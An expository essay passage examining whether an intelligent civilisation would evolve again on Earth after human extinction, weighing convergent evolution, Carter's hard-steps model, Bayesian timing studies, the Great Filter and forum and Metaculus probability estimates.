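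The Australian astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver, in *Paleontological Tests* (2007), argues against what he calls the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, which holds that there is a niche for intelligence and that other species are waiting to fill it. The name comes from the 1968 film in which apes take over after a nuclear war has ruined human society. The astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan had supported the idea with fossil skulls, which show brains growing larger relative to bodies over the past 200 million years. Lineweaver answered that people choose to plot brain size because human brains are so large. A plot of nose length in the ancestors of elephants would also rise steadily, but noses in general have not been getting longer. On his chart, brain size stays flat in most lineages after they split from the human one.

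Dolphins, birds, and the hoofed animals and carnivores are exceptions, and Lineweaver explains them by shared ancestry. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a small brain and a set of genes that could make it larger. He therefore doesn't count big brains that its descendants evolved using those genes as independent cases. In a later essay for Inference, he adds that even eyes and wings have evolved repeatedly only within the one branch of life whose cells have a nucleus.

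These objections matter a great deal for life on other planets, which was Lineweaver's subject, but much less for re-evolution on Earth. A successor here would inherit the shared genes, so if those genes make large brains easier to evolve, the descendants of chimpanzees or baboons would benefit. Re-evolution also needs only one lineage to go far enough, not a general trend. Gould himself argued in 1996 that the most complex animals can grow more complex even if the average lineage does not, much as a drunk who staggers at random beside a wall will sometimes end up far from it.

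Lineweaver's remaining argument is harder to answer. He says that if human-like intelligence were so useful, we should see many independent examples of it, perhaps on separate continents, but there is only one. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar argument against Sagan in 1995. He said that of more than 28 major groups of animals, intelligence had evolved in one, with a second case doubtful, and that high intelligence had evolved in only a small subdivision of the primates.

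Conway Morris concedes more of this than his talk of inevitability suggests. University of Edinburgh's *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* (2024) summarises a lecture from 2006–07 in which he took the play, song and tool-making of crows as signs that sentience was bound to evolve. By 2022 he was stressing a "yawning chasm" between humans and all other living animals, which in his view never teach, never speak and never ask why. But if no other living animal has crossed that chasm, crows and octopuses cannot show that human-level intelligence is convergent. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) attributes his confidence to religious faith. Conway Morris is open about being a Christian, but his faith doesn't make him wrong, and the gap in his argument doesn't depend on it.

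### What a civilisation needs besides cleverness

Sagan and Lineweaver both used the ability to build a radio telescope as their test of human-like intelligence. No individual could invent and build one alone, because it depends on cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it.

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and released a better reward. One of the 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage within 30 hours, and none of the capuchins did within 53. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another, copied one another's actions and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did little of this.

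The gap may be narrower than that experiment suggests. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary failed for three months to get food from a device that took several steps to operate. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. Chimpanzees can learn techniques they would not have invented, but there is still little evidence that wild chimpanzees improve a technique generation after generation.

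The ingredients of a technological civilisation have very different records.

| Ingredient | Cases outside the human lineage | Cases within it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible problem solving | Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots, octopuses | Many species |
| Skilled manipulation | Primate hands, elephant trunks, octopus arms, crow beaks | Many species |
| Social learning | Apes, dolphins, songbirds and others | Many species |
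| Extensive cumulative culture | No clear case | One |
| Language with open-ended meanings | None known | One, perhaps shared with Neanderthals |
| Large-scale cooperation | Ants, termites and bees, mostly among close relatives | One among strangers |
| Making fire | None known | Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* |
| Farming | Ants, termites and beetles that grow fungus | Several separate inventions by *Homo sapiens* |
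| Fossil-fuelled industry | None known | One, which spread from Britain |

Farming began separately in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within the past 12,000 years or so, and writing arose independently in at least Mesopotamia, China and Mexico. This suggests that a species like *Homo sapiens* can develop cities and record-keeping more than once, although people lived for some 300,000 years before they began to farm. Industry spread too quickly to show whether a second society would have developed it independently.

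Modern humans were not the only humans to make fire. Archaeologists reported in December 2025 that people at Barnham in eastern England, probably early Neanderthals, used the mineral pyrite to make fire about 400,000 years ago. But Neanderthals and modern humans descend from a common ancestor that already had a large brain and stone tools, so they are not independent examples of human-level intelligence evolving. At most, they suggest that the later steps toward it are easier for an ape that already has a large brain and stone tools.

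### Why only once?

Most clever animals lack something that civilisation needs. Octopuses usually live only a year or two, and mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young have no parent to learn from. Dolphins have no hands and could not light a fire. Crows and parrots must stay light enough to fly. Elephants have long lives, close families and a dexterous trunk, but they have only one trunk to hold and shape things with, and their calves are born years apart. The traits civilisation needs may be fairly common individually but very rare in combination. If so, an ape would be a far better starting point for evolving a civilisation than an equally clever bird.

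Mills and colleagues describe three ways to explain an innovation that seems to have evolved only once. It may be improbable. It may be fairly likely, but the first species to achieve it then shuts out the rest. Or it may have evolved several times, and the evidence of the other cases has vanished. Some researchers think our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction, so humans may have shut out rivals. If so, human extinction would remove that barrier. But humans could not have blocked other species during the roughly 400 million years that animals lived on land before humans existed.

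Large-brained animals have mostly appeared in the past few tens of millions of years, so there were few real opportunities for human-level intelligence to evolve before then. On Lineweaver's scale of brain size relative to body size, an average living mammal scores 1, and the shared ancestor of dolphins and humans scored about 0.2. Some lineages have had large brains for longer than ours has, including dolphins, which have had them for about 20 million years. So a handful of promising lineages have had perhaps 10 or 20 million years each, and one of them built a civilisation. People can observe this record only because it led to them, and it is compatible with both good and very poor odds of human-level intelligence evolving again in the next 500 million years.

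### Could we have missed an earlier one?

The count of one assumes that an earlier civilisation would have left traces. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether an industrial society living on land between about 400 million and 4 million years ago would have done so.

Few direct remains of an ancient civilisation would survive. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev desert, is only 1.8 million years old. The ocean floor holds no sediment older than about 170 million years. Palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so they could easily miss a species that lasted as briefly as ours has so far. Schmidt and Frank concluded that we are unlikely to find objects or fossils from a civilisation older than about 4 million years.

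Chemical traces would last longer but would be hard to interpret. Our industrial age will probably appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick, with altered carbon, extra metals and signs of warming. A similar layer formed about 56 million years ago, when a rapid release of carbon warmed the planet by 5 to 7°C in a disturbance that lasted 100,000 to 200,000 years. Volcanic activity is a likelier cause than an earlier industry. Plastics or plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 81 million years, would be stronger evidence of industry, but another species might never have made them. An earlier industry could even have left fuel for later ones. If its carbon emissions starved the oceans of oxygen, organic matter would have been buried and eventually turned into fossil fuel.

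Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that any such civilisation existed. A review, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), suggests looking for signs of ancient mining as well. Humans found rich ores and thick coal seams near the surface, apparently untouched, but many of those seams were deep underground in the age of the dinosaurs. Fossil skulls are probably better evidence. Humans came from a line of increasingly large-brained apes that left thousands of fossils over several million years, and palaeontologists have found nothing comparable in older rocks.

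## What can our own arrival tell us about the odds?

The only civilisation in the fossil record is our own, which makes the record biased evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet that has life or on only one in a trillion, everyone who asks whether it evolved on their own planet will find that it did. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to examine the evidence.

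Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked whether the success of blind evolution shows that engineers could build a mind as capable as a human one. They pointed out that even if only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced human-level intelligence, every civilisation would still find that it had evolved on one of those planets. The fact that humans evolved therefore cannot by itself show that evolving them was easy.

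The dates at which things evolved contain more information, but the same bias distorts them. The economist Robin Hanson explains how with an analogy. Suppose that each of a hundred million prisoners has one hour to pick three locks in order, and that the locks take a minute, 100 hours and 10,000 hours on average. About 50 prisoners will get out. If they compare their times, they will find that the second and third locks each took them about 20 minutes on average, and that they had about 20 minutes to spare. They could tell from these times that the first lock was easy, but not that the third was a hundred times harder than the second.

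### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter applied this reasoning to human evolution in 1983. The sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared after nearly 5 billion. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so Carter thought it unlikely that the two would match by chance. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, people should have found themselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, so it never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it tends to appear late in the star's life.

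Carter explained the long wait by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, transitions expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrated the idea with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

The mathematics is short. Let *T* be the length of the habitable window, and suppose that a step has an expected waiting time *t* much longer than *T*. The chance that it happens within the window is then about *T*/*t*. If evolution must complete *n* such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all is about

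*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ).

The factor *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) appears because the steps can be ordered in *n*! ways and only one of them works. The chance is proportional to *T*ⁿ, so a longer window greatly increases it when there are many hard steps.

The spacing follows from the same assumptions. A hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, because its chance per year is tiny and constant. Among the rare planets that complete every step, the *n* dates are therefore distributed like *n* random points on a line. They divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). This length doesn't depend on the waiting times *t*, which is why the escaped prisoners took equally long over two very different locks.

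Suppose, for example, that a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and that intelligence requires three steps, each with an expected wait of 50 billion years. Each step on its own has about a 1 in 10 chance of happening within that window. The chance of completing all three in order is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 6, or about 1 in 6,000. On planets where all three happen, they happen on average after 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 billion years, which leaves 1.25 billion years before the planet becomes uninhabitable. If the window were twice as long, the chance would be about eight times as high.

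The formula can also be used to estimate the number of hard steps in Earth's past, since *n* should be roughly the time already used divided by the time remaining. Carter first assumed that life had another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. When climate models reduced that to about 1 billion, he raised his estimate to between four and eight. Graham and colleagues calculated a longer future for plants, which would lower the estimate to two or three. A limit of 500 million years for large animals would raise it to about nine. None of these figures is precise, because individual histories vary widely around the averages.

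### Why a quick last step need not be an easy one

Our ancestors went from apes to city-builders in no more than 8 million years, but this does not show that another ape could easily do the same in the hundreds of millions of years available. How long a change takes is different from how long it takes to begin. Suppose that a chimpanzee-like species starts evolving towards civilisation once in a billion years on average, and that the change then takes 6 million years. Its descendants would look back on the same 6 million years of change as they would if such species started every 10 million years.

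The change from ape to civilisation began soon after apes appeared, which is mildly encouraging and better evidence than how long the change took. Apes have existed for about 25 million years. Suppose civilisation became possible as soon as they appeared and will remain possible for another 500 million years. If the step from ape to civilisation were hard, a success would be equally likely to come at any time in those 525 million years, so there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of it coming in the first 25 million. If the step were easy, such an early success would be unsurprising.

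This argument assumes that apes, or animals equally well prepared, would have existed for the whole period. If such animals usually die out within 30 million years, any success will usually come early, however unlikely it was. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* makes the more general point that if disasters can undo evolutionary progress, even hard steps may have followed one another quickly in the histories that succeed. The human lineage's early success is therefore only weak evidence that the last step was fairly easy.

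### Which steps would a successor have to repeat?

Under the hard-steps model, a successor's odds of evolving depend only on the hard steps still ahead of the surviving animals. Evolution would not have to start again from a sterile planet or from the beginning of Gould's tape, so re-evolution is not necessarily hopeless even though the model implies that Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

On the three-step planet, the chance of civilisation was 1 in 6,000. If all three hard steps came before the first animals, and everything since then was easy, a successor would be very likely to evolve after human extinction. If the last hard step was the one from ape to civilisation, with an expected wait of 50 billion years, a successor would have about a 1 per cent chance of taking it within 500 million years. If the expected wait was 5 trillion years, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. People on these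 planets would see much the same history and could hold the same beliefs about their own luck, yet the chance of a successor would be very different.

Carter's own list of six candidates shows how much a successor might inherit. He took most of the dates from the palaeontologist William Schopf.

| Candidate hard step | Approximate date | Would a successor have to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Too early to date | No |
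| Photosynthesising bacteria | 3.5 billion years ago | No |
| Cells with a nucleus | 1.8 to 2.5 billion years ago | No |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion years ago | No |
| Large multicellular animals | 0.6 billion years ago | Only if the catastrophe killed them all |
| Large-brained, civilised animals | Now | Yes, at least in part |

The intervals between the intermediate steps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, which is fairly even, as the model requires. But only the interval between the first large animals and humans matters for re-evolution, and the table does not show where in those 600 million years any hard part lay. It might have been the evolution of a brain that could grow large without needing more energy than the body could supply. Mammals and birds already have such brains, so a successor could inherit one. It might equally have been the evolution of language, which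 a successor could not inherit from any surviving species.

Nearly every such list includes human intelligence, and Mills and colleagues found the origin of *Homo sapiens* in every list they surveyed. One reason is a rule, proposed by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler in 1986, that a hard step should have happened only once. The other five of Carter's six steps would count in favour of re-evolution, because they were improbable but have already happened and would not need to happen again. But the intelligence step would count heavily against it.

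### Estimating the odds from the dates

Several researchers have tried to turn these dates into probabilities using Bayesian statistics. In this method, a researcher gives each possible value a starting weight, called a prior, and then adjusts the weights to fit the evidence. The choice of prior matters a great deal here because there is so little evidence.

Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable, which many people had taken as a sign that life begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that this early start was compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of life beginning, because observers may take billions of years to evolve and so could exist only where life began early. Their estimate of that chance depended mainly on the prior they chose. Finding one form of life with a separate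 origin would be much stronger evidence that life begins easily.

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligent observers as two random processes and estimated their rates together. He asked what would probably happen if Earth's history ran again from the beginning. He found that a quick origin of life was at least three times as likely as a slow one, and that the odds were about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again. He could rule out that intelligence usually evolves in much less than a billion years from the first life, since it took several billion here.

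Those 3 to 2 odds are for Kipping's second process, which covers everything between the first cells and human civilisation, including the evolution of complex cells and animals. They are not the odds of intelligence re-evolving after human extinction, because a successor descended from chimpanzees would begin very near the end of that process. Even for a rerun of the whole process, odds of 3 to 2 are only a slight preference, and Kipping treated the matter as open.

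Kipping's later paper, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), shows how an early event can overcome the selection effect. It uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago, about 0.2 billion years after Earth had oceans. When life starts early, the minimum odds in favour of a quick origin are *T*/(2*t*), where *T* is the length of the window and *t* is the delay before the first evidence of life. With a window of 5.3 billion years, that gives about 13 to 1. The odds stay above 10 to 1 even if an earlier, vanished civilisation had existed 350 million years ago. Kipping warns that the new date may be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

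An easy origin of life would not directly affect a successor's chances, because life would need to start again only if the catastrophe had sterilised Earth. But if some part of the path to civilisation is extremely unlikely and the origin of life is not, the unlikely part must come later, and a successor might have to repeat it.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, extended the calculation to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They allowed the expected wait for each to be anything from about five minutes, the doubling time of the fastest bacteria, to ten billion billion years, and gave equal weight to every factor of ten in between. Before they considered the dates of the transitions on Earth, 18 per cent of the weight lay on combinations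 of waits that gave a planet like Earth better than a 1 per cent chance of completing all four. Accounting for the dates and the selection effect reduced that share to 0.03 per cent.

That result depends on the prior, which supplies the weight on the slowest transitions. The dates rule out very fast transitions, because evolution on Earth was slow. But they cannot distinguish a transition that takes a trillion years on average from one that takes a billion trillion, because both would look the same on the planets where intelligence evolved in time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how much they would have to restrict the prior to reach a more hopeful answer. With three transitions, they would have to assume that none took more than 40 billion years on average to get even a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence is above 10 per cent. They thought this assumption too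 strong to make in ignorance, and it probably is for the origin of complex cells. A much shorter maximum average time is easier to defend for the last few steps from a clever ape, because biologists know much more about the starting point and the changes involved.

The answer would also change if an evolutionary transition had happened more than once. Multicellular life evolved independently more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that its evolution cannot be astronomically rare. We have no comparable count for human-level intelligence.

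Lineweaver made a different criticism of the study in his review for Inference. He compared it to timing a crow as it solves a series of puzzles of unknown difficulty. Repeating the test with more crows would show that the puzzles solved quickly are easy and the slow ones hard, but the results would not apply to planets without crows. Complex cells, sex and human intelligence are transitions in the history of our own lineage, and he saw no reason to expect life elsewhere to go through them. He likened the study to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when it would happen on other planets.

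Hanson answered him in a letter to Inference (2022). He argued that planets where civilisation is more likely will make up a larger share of the planets that produce one, so Earth's chance must be fairly typical of those planets, which limits how much it can differ from the chance elsewhere. He added that the absence of visible civilisations sets a separate limit.

The disagreement about other planets doesn't matter for re-evolution, since a successor would evolve on Earth from relatives of ours. But Lineweaver's reply to the letter is relevant, because he rewrote Hanson's argument to compare branches of the tree of life instead of planets. He said the chance comes out as zero on every branch but ours.

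The zeros are evidence that the step is not quick and easy from every starting point. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the first technological species on any planet will always find that it is the only one, whether intelligence evolves there often or only once. If elephants or monkeys had built cities 10 million years ago, they would be the ones asking the question, and humans would probably not have evolved.

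### Did oxygen set the timetable?

Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because Earth became fit for them late, whereas Carter assumed that nothing in particular had delayed them until 4.5 billion years into Earth's history. People can live permanently only where the air holds more than about half of today's oxygen, and fires need still more. Earth's air had almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history and did not reliably reach modern levels until about 400 million years ago. On this account, the great transitions came in sequence as the environment changed, and none of them was hard.

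In their view, lost evidence could also explain why those transitions seem to have happened only once. About 90 to 140 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium and kept it as a working part of its cell, much as the ancestor of plants had done more than a billion years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the group had died out long ago, nobody would know that cells had gained photosynthesis this way twice. A successful group can also prevent a repeat. Photosynthetic life, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

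If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligent life looks much more likely to evolve again, because Earth already has the oxygen and surviving animals would not have to wait for it. But they do not claim that they have disproved the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. They also accept that the rise in oxygen may itself have been unlikely. Even if it was, a successor would still benefit from the oxygen already in the air.

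Oxygen cannot account for the whole delay. Animals have had enough of it for 400 million years, yet only one lineage has produced a civilisation. If the window for technological animals opened 400 million years ago and will close in 500 million to a billion years, humans arrived between about 29 and 44 per cent of the way through. That timing fits a single hard step, which could fall anywhere in the window and would make a successor very unlikely. It fits equally well a step that takes about 400 million years on average, in which case a successor starting from scratch among early land animals would have about a 70 per cent chance of appearing in the next 500 million years.

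Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea by assuming that land vertebrates could evolve only once there was enough oxygen, and intelligence only once there were land vertebrates. This made fast transitions much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still fell on rates so slow that intelligence had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. Their prior again allowed for extremely slow transitions, and the dates could not rule them out.

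### The empty sky

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considered the argument that chimpanzees or other mammals would probably replace us, since our ancestors took only a few million years to get from apes to humans and Earth has hundreds of millions left. He called the inference "too quick" because the universe seems to be empty of other civilisations, which suggests that some part of the path to civilisation is extraordinarily unlikely.

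A civilisation with slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that. If civilisations were common, one should have reached Earth long ago, yet none seems to have. This is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless planets from giving rise to civilisations that spread among the stars, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) traces the idea back to Carter. Hanson lists nine stages on the way to such a civilisation, and eight of them are in Earth's past.

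In his letter to Inference, Hanson used deliberately generous assumptions to limit how many stars could have had a planet that reached our level. He assumed that such a planet had only a one in a million chance of producing a civilisation visible across its whole galaxy within the next 10 million years. Because our galaxy has about 200 billion stars and no visible civilisation, he inferred that fewer than 1 star in 200 had a planet that reached our level by 10 million years ago. Extending the search to 100,000 nearby galaxies lowered the figure to 1 in 200,000. The limit is lower still if civilisations are more likely to spread.

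The emptiness of the sky is evidence that lifeless planets rarely give rise to interstellar civilisations, but it does not show which part of the path is the obstacle. It might be the origin of complex cells, which a successor would inherit, or the step from clever animals to technology, which a successor would have to take again. It might also lie ahead of us, if civilisations usually destroy themselves or never travel far. Some scientists doubt that the silence needs explaining, since most people who search for alien signals think they have searched very little of the sky so far, according to Mills and colleagues.

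MacAskill's objection therefore defeats the confident claim that apes would soon replace us, but it gives only limited support to the opposite claim. Any obstacle before the first apes could help explain the universe's apparent emptiness even if intelligence would be likely to evolve again after us. One such obstacle is the origin of complex cells, which took more than a billion years and which biologists find far more puzzling than the growth of an ape's brain, so it would be a mistake to put most of the filter in the last few million years. Kipping's result slightly favors a later filter, because an easy origin of life leaves one fewer early obstacle to explain the silence.

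### Evidence from outside the human line

How much we can learn from our own existence depends partly on which of two disputed philosophical assumptions we accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Our existence is then little evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because observers will always find that it evolved, however unlikely that was. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories that imply more observers, since more observers means more chances to be one. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily has many more observers, so this assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily.

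Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that adopting the assumption ruled out extremely slow transitions. They rejected it for their main result because it also implies, before any astronomical observation, that the universe is almost certainly enormous or infinite. Shulman and Bostrom noted the same weakness, that the support for the view that intelligence evolves easily comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from biology. Anyone who accepts the assumption has a strong general reason to hold that view, though the reason applies more directly to whole planets than to the species left after a pandemic kills off humanity.

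Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that holds up whichever assumption is right, and found some in species that are not our ancestors. Every ability humans needed had to evolve in the human line, or nobody would be here to notice, but our existence doesn't depend on whether octopuses can open jars or crows can use tools. If such abilities had been astronomically hard to evolve, we should expect to find them only in our own line, but they have appeared in several others. Problem-solving in octopuses, crows and elephants is therefore much less biased evidence of what evolution tends to do than problem-solving in apes.

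In slides on the subject, Shulman left open three interpretations of such animals' intelligence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the worm-like ancestor we share with them. Evolution may reach the level of a chimpanzee or a crow easily and then face a hard step to the human level. Or the ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually adaptable kind of nervous system, without which its descendants would never have included observers. The selection effect still applies to this ancestor because it belongs to our own line.

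That last possibility would make intelligence rare on other planets, but it would not stop a successor from evolving here, because surviving octopuses, crows and monkeys have all inherited the same nervous system. The obstacle to re-evolution would be a hard step between clever animals and human-level ones, which no octopus or crow has taken. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence rules out many versions of the idea that human intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve, but not all of them.

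## What probabilities have people given, and do they hold up?

The evidence so far is compatible with the last step to human-level intelligence being either easy or very hard. Several people have still given probabilities for intelligent life evolving again, mostly in online discussions, and their numbers are far apart. Harling supposed a 95 per cent chance that it would never evolve again after an asteroid impact at least as bad as the one 66 million years ago, and a 70 per cent chance after a pathogen that infects only humans. He made up both figures to illustrate an argument. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a formula to calculate a 0.0513 per cent chance, about 1 in 2,000, that intelligent life would never evolve again after a repeat of that impact, so other people can check his figure.

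### From an average wait to a probability

The formula treats re-evolution like the decay of a radioactive atom. Suppose that a successor civilisation is equally likely to arise in any year after human extinction, and that the average wait for one is *m* years. The chance of success in any single year is then 1/*m*. The chance of failure in every one of *W* years, where *W* is the length of the habitable window, is (1 − 1/*m*) multiplied by itself *W* times. When *m* is large, that is almost exactly

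P(no re-evolution) = e^(−*W*/*m*),

where e is about 2.718. If the average wait is as long as the window, the chance of failure is 37 per cent. The table gives the results for four average waits and three windows. The shortest window is the one that would apply if a supercontinent ended the age of mammals, and the other two are the ends of the likely range for large animals.

| Average wait (*m*) | No successor in 250 million years | No successor in 500 million years | No successor in 1 billion years |
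|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| 132 million years | 15% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion years | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 10 billion years | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Grilo's figure assumes an average wait of 132 million years and a window of a billion years. With half that window, the chance that intelligent life fails to evolve again is more than 40 times as high, and with a quarter of it, about 300 times as high. The length of the window matters much less if the average wait is 10 billion years, because failure is likely with any of these windows.

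The average wait here is the time for intelligent life to evolve anywhere on the planet, and several lineages could be candidates at once. If five lineages each had an average wait of 10 billion years, the average wait for the first success among them would be 2 billion. The chance of no success within a billion years would be 61 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single lineage.

The yearly chance of a civilisation evolving cannot be exactly constant. If evolution had to start from small mammals, the chance would be zero for at least the first million years after an impact, and it would fall again as food and oxygen ran short near the end of the window. Assuming a constant chance causes a tolerable error when the window is much longer than the unavoidable delay, but the error matters more if evolution has to start from small mammals and has only 250 million years.

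### Where the 132 million years comes from

An impact caused the last mass extinction, 66 million years ago. Grilo took this as the average time evolution would need to produce an intelligent species from the survivors of such an impact, if nothing interrupted it. He also assumed that catastrophes of that size come 66 million years apart on average. After each catastrophe, an intelligent species would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of evolving before the next one. He concluded that catastrophes would double the expected wait to 132 million years.

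The doubling is a mistake. If each attempt ends with whichever event comes first, an attempt lasts 33 million years on average, and the two attempts needed on average take 66 million. A constant yearly chance also implies that evolution is no closer to success after 50 million years than at the start, so a second asteroid wouldn't set it back. On Grilo's assumptions, the average wait is 66 million years, and the chance that intelligent life fails to evolve within a billion years is about 1 in 4 million.

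His mistake therefore made the estimate more cautious and may have brought it closer to the truth, because evolution builds on earlier changes, which an asteroid can destroy. If a successor needed 66 million years without interruption, the average wait would be about 113 million years, not far from Grilo's figure.

The larger problem is that the 66 million years is a single observation, so the average wait could be much shorter or longer. If waits follow Grilo's formula, one wait of 66 million years gives a 90 per cent confidence range for the average of about 22 million to 1.3 billion years. At the top of that range, the chance that intelligent life fails to evolve again within a billion years is 46 per cent.

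Someone who doesn't know the average can consider all the possible values instead of choosing one. Suppose they start by giving equal weight to every factor of ten, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did for the great transitions. After one observed wait of *t* years, the weight on each value of *m* is proportional to 1/*m* × (1/*m*)e^(−*t*/*m*). Averaging the chance of failure over those weights gives a simple result:

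P(no re-evolution) = *t* / (*t* + *W*).

With *t* at 66 million years and *W* at a billion, the averaged formula gives 6 per cent, about 120 times Grilo's estimate. In a separate exchange, Grilo took the roughly 5.5 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split as the average wait and got a chance of failure of about 10⁻⁷⁹, compared with 0.5 per cent from the averaged formula. He added straight away that the real probability was higher because the model might be wrong.

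Even 6 per cent is probably too low, because the calculation leaves out the observation selection effect. Once that effect is included, the observed wait sets no upper limit on the average wait, and the estimate depends on how long a wait one considers possible at the outset.

One of Grilo's critics on the forum made a different objection, based on theories of why humans became so intelligent. Some evolutionary psychologists think our ancestors preferred clever mates, much as peahens prefer showy tails. If that is right, human intelligence might be an accident that would never happen again, just as other birds haven't evolved tails like peacocks' in the millions of years peacocks have existed. The critic thought even a modest belief in such a theory should substantially lower anyone's confidence in a successor. Grilo answered that there is little data for testing these theories, so he gave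 significant weight to how long the transition took. But that length is also only one piece of data, and the theories at least address what caused the transition.

### Doubt about the model

Grilo suggested a 1 per cent chance that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe. This mostly reflected his expectation that when humans did die out, they would have accepted it because their AI or posthuman descendants would live on. He did not mean it as an estimate of re-evolution. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought Grilo should allow more for "some unknown filter" that makes intelligence unlikely to evolve again. Citing observation selection effects, he put a 20 per cent chance on such a filter preventing intelligent life from re-evolving.

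An unknown filter can be combined with Grilo's formula in a few lines. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a hard step lies between the surviving animals and civilisation, with an average wait of 10 billion years, and an 80 per cent chance that Grilo's 132 million years is right. Over a billion years, the chance that no successor arises is

0.20 × 0.905 + 0.80 × 0.0005 = 0.181, or about 18 per cent.

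Nearly all of this comes from the first term. Replacing Grilo's 132 million years with 66 million or 5.5 million leaves the total at 18 per cent, so making the optimistic model more precise would hardly help. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent, someone would have to put the chance of the hard step below about 1 in 1,900. The fossil record and the dates of the great transitions don't justify that much confidence.

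The result also depends on how the probabilities are averaged. The critic who raised sexual selection preferred the geometric mean for uncertain probabilities, which multiplies them instead of adding them. With the same weights, it would give about 0.2 per cent. But the ordinary mean is right for one person who is unsure which of two models is true. If 20 of a hundred planets had the hard step and 80 did not, about 18 would never have a successor, so someone who didn't know which planet they were on should put the chance of failure at about 18 per cent. Grilo argued that a person's single best estimate should be the ordinary mean of the probabilities they consider possible, so his own rule leads to 18 per cent once he accepts the 20 per cent weight.

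The 20 per cent weight on the hard step is a judgement, and the chance of failure is roughly nine-tenths of that weight. Someone who gives the hard step a 50 per cent chance would put the chance of failure at about 45 per cent. So most of the disagreement about re-evolution is about this weight, which depends on how people read the evidence on hard steps.

Greenblatt then halved his 20 per cent figure because aliens might also use the resources that humanity left behind. This gave a 10 per cent chance that no group would be able to use them once all intelligent civilisation on Earth was gone. This is an estimate of something different, since an alien civilisation isn't a successor on Earth. He also treated the two possibilities as independent. If intelligence failed to return here because the step from clever animals to civilisation is very hard, aliens would probably have faced a similar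 step, and there would be fewer of them. Aliens should therefore be less likely than usual in the cases where Earth has no successor, so 10 per cent is probably too low for someone who starts from 20.

He later moved towards thinking re-evolution more likely, because the time between the first primates and civilisation was quite short, but he gave no new number. A modest change is reasonable, since humanity's early success is weak evidence that the last step is easy.

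### A forecast that nobody will score

The only estimate from a sizeable group comes from the Metaculus question *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains* (2022). Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. In October 2025, the 93 forecasters on this question collectively gave a 40 per cent chance that a new civilisation would evolve.

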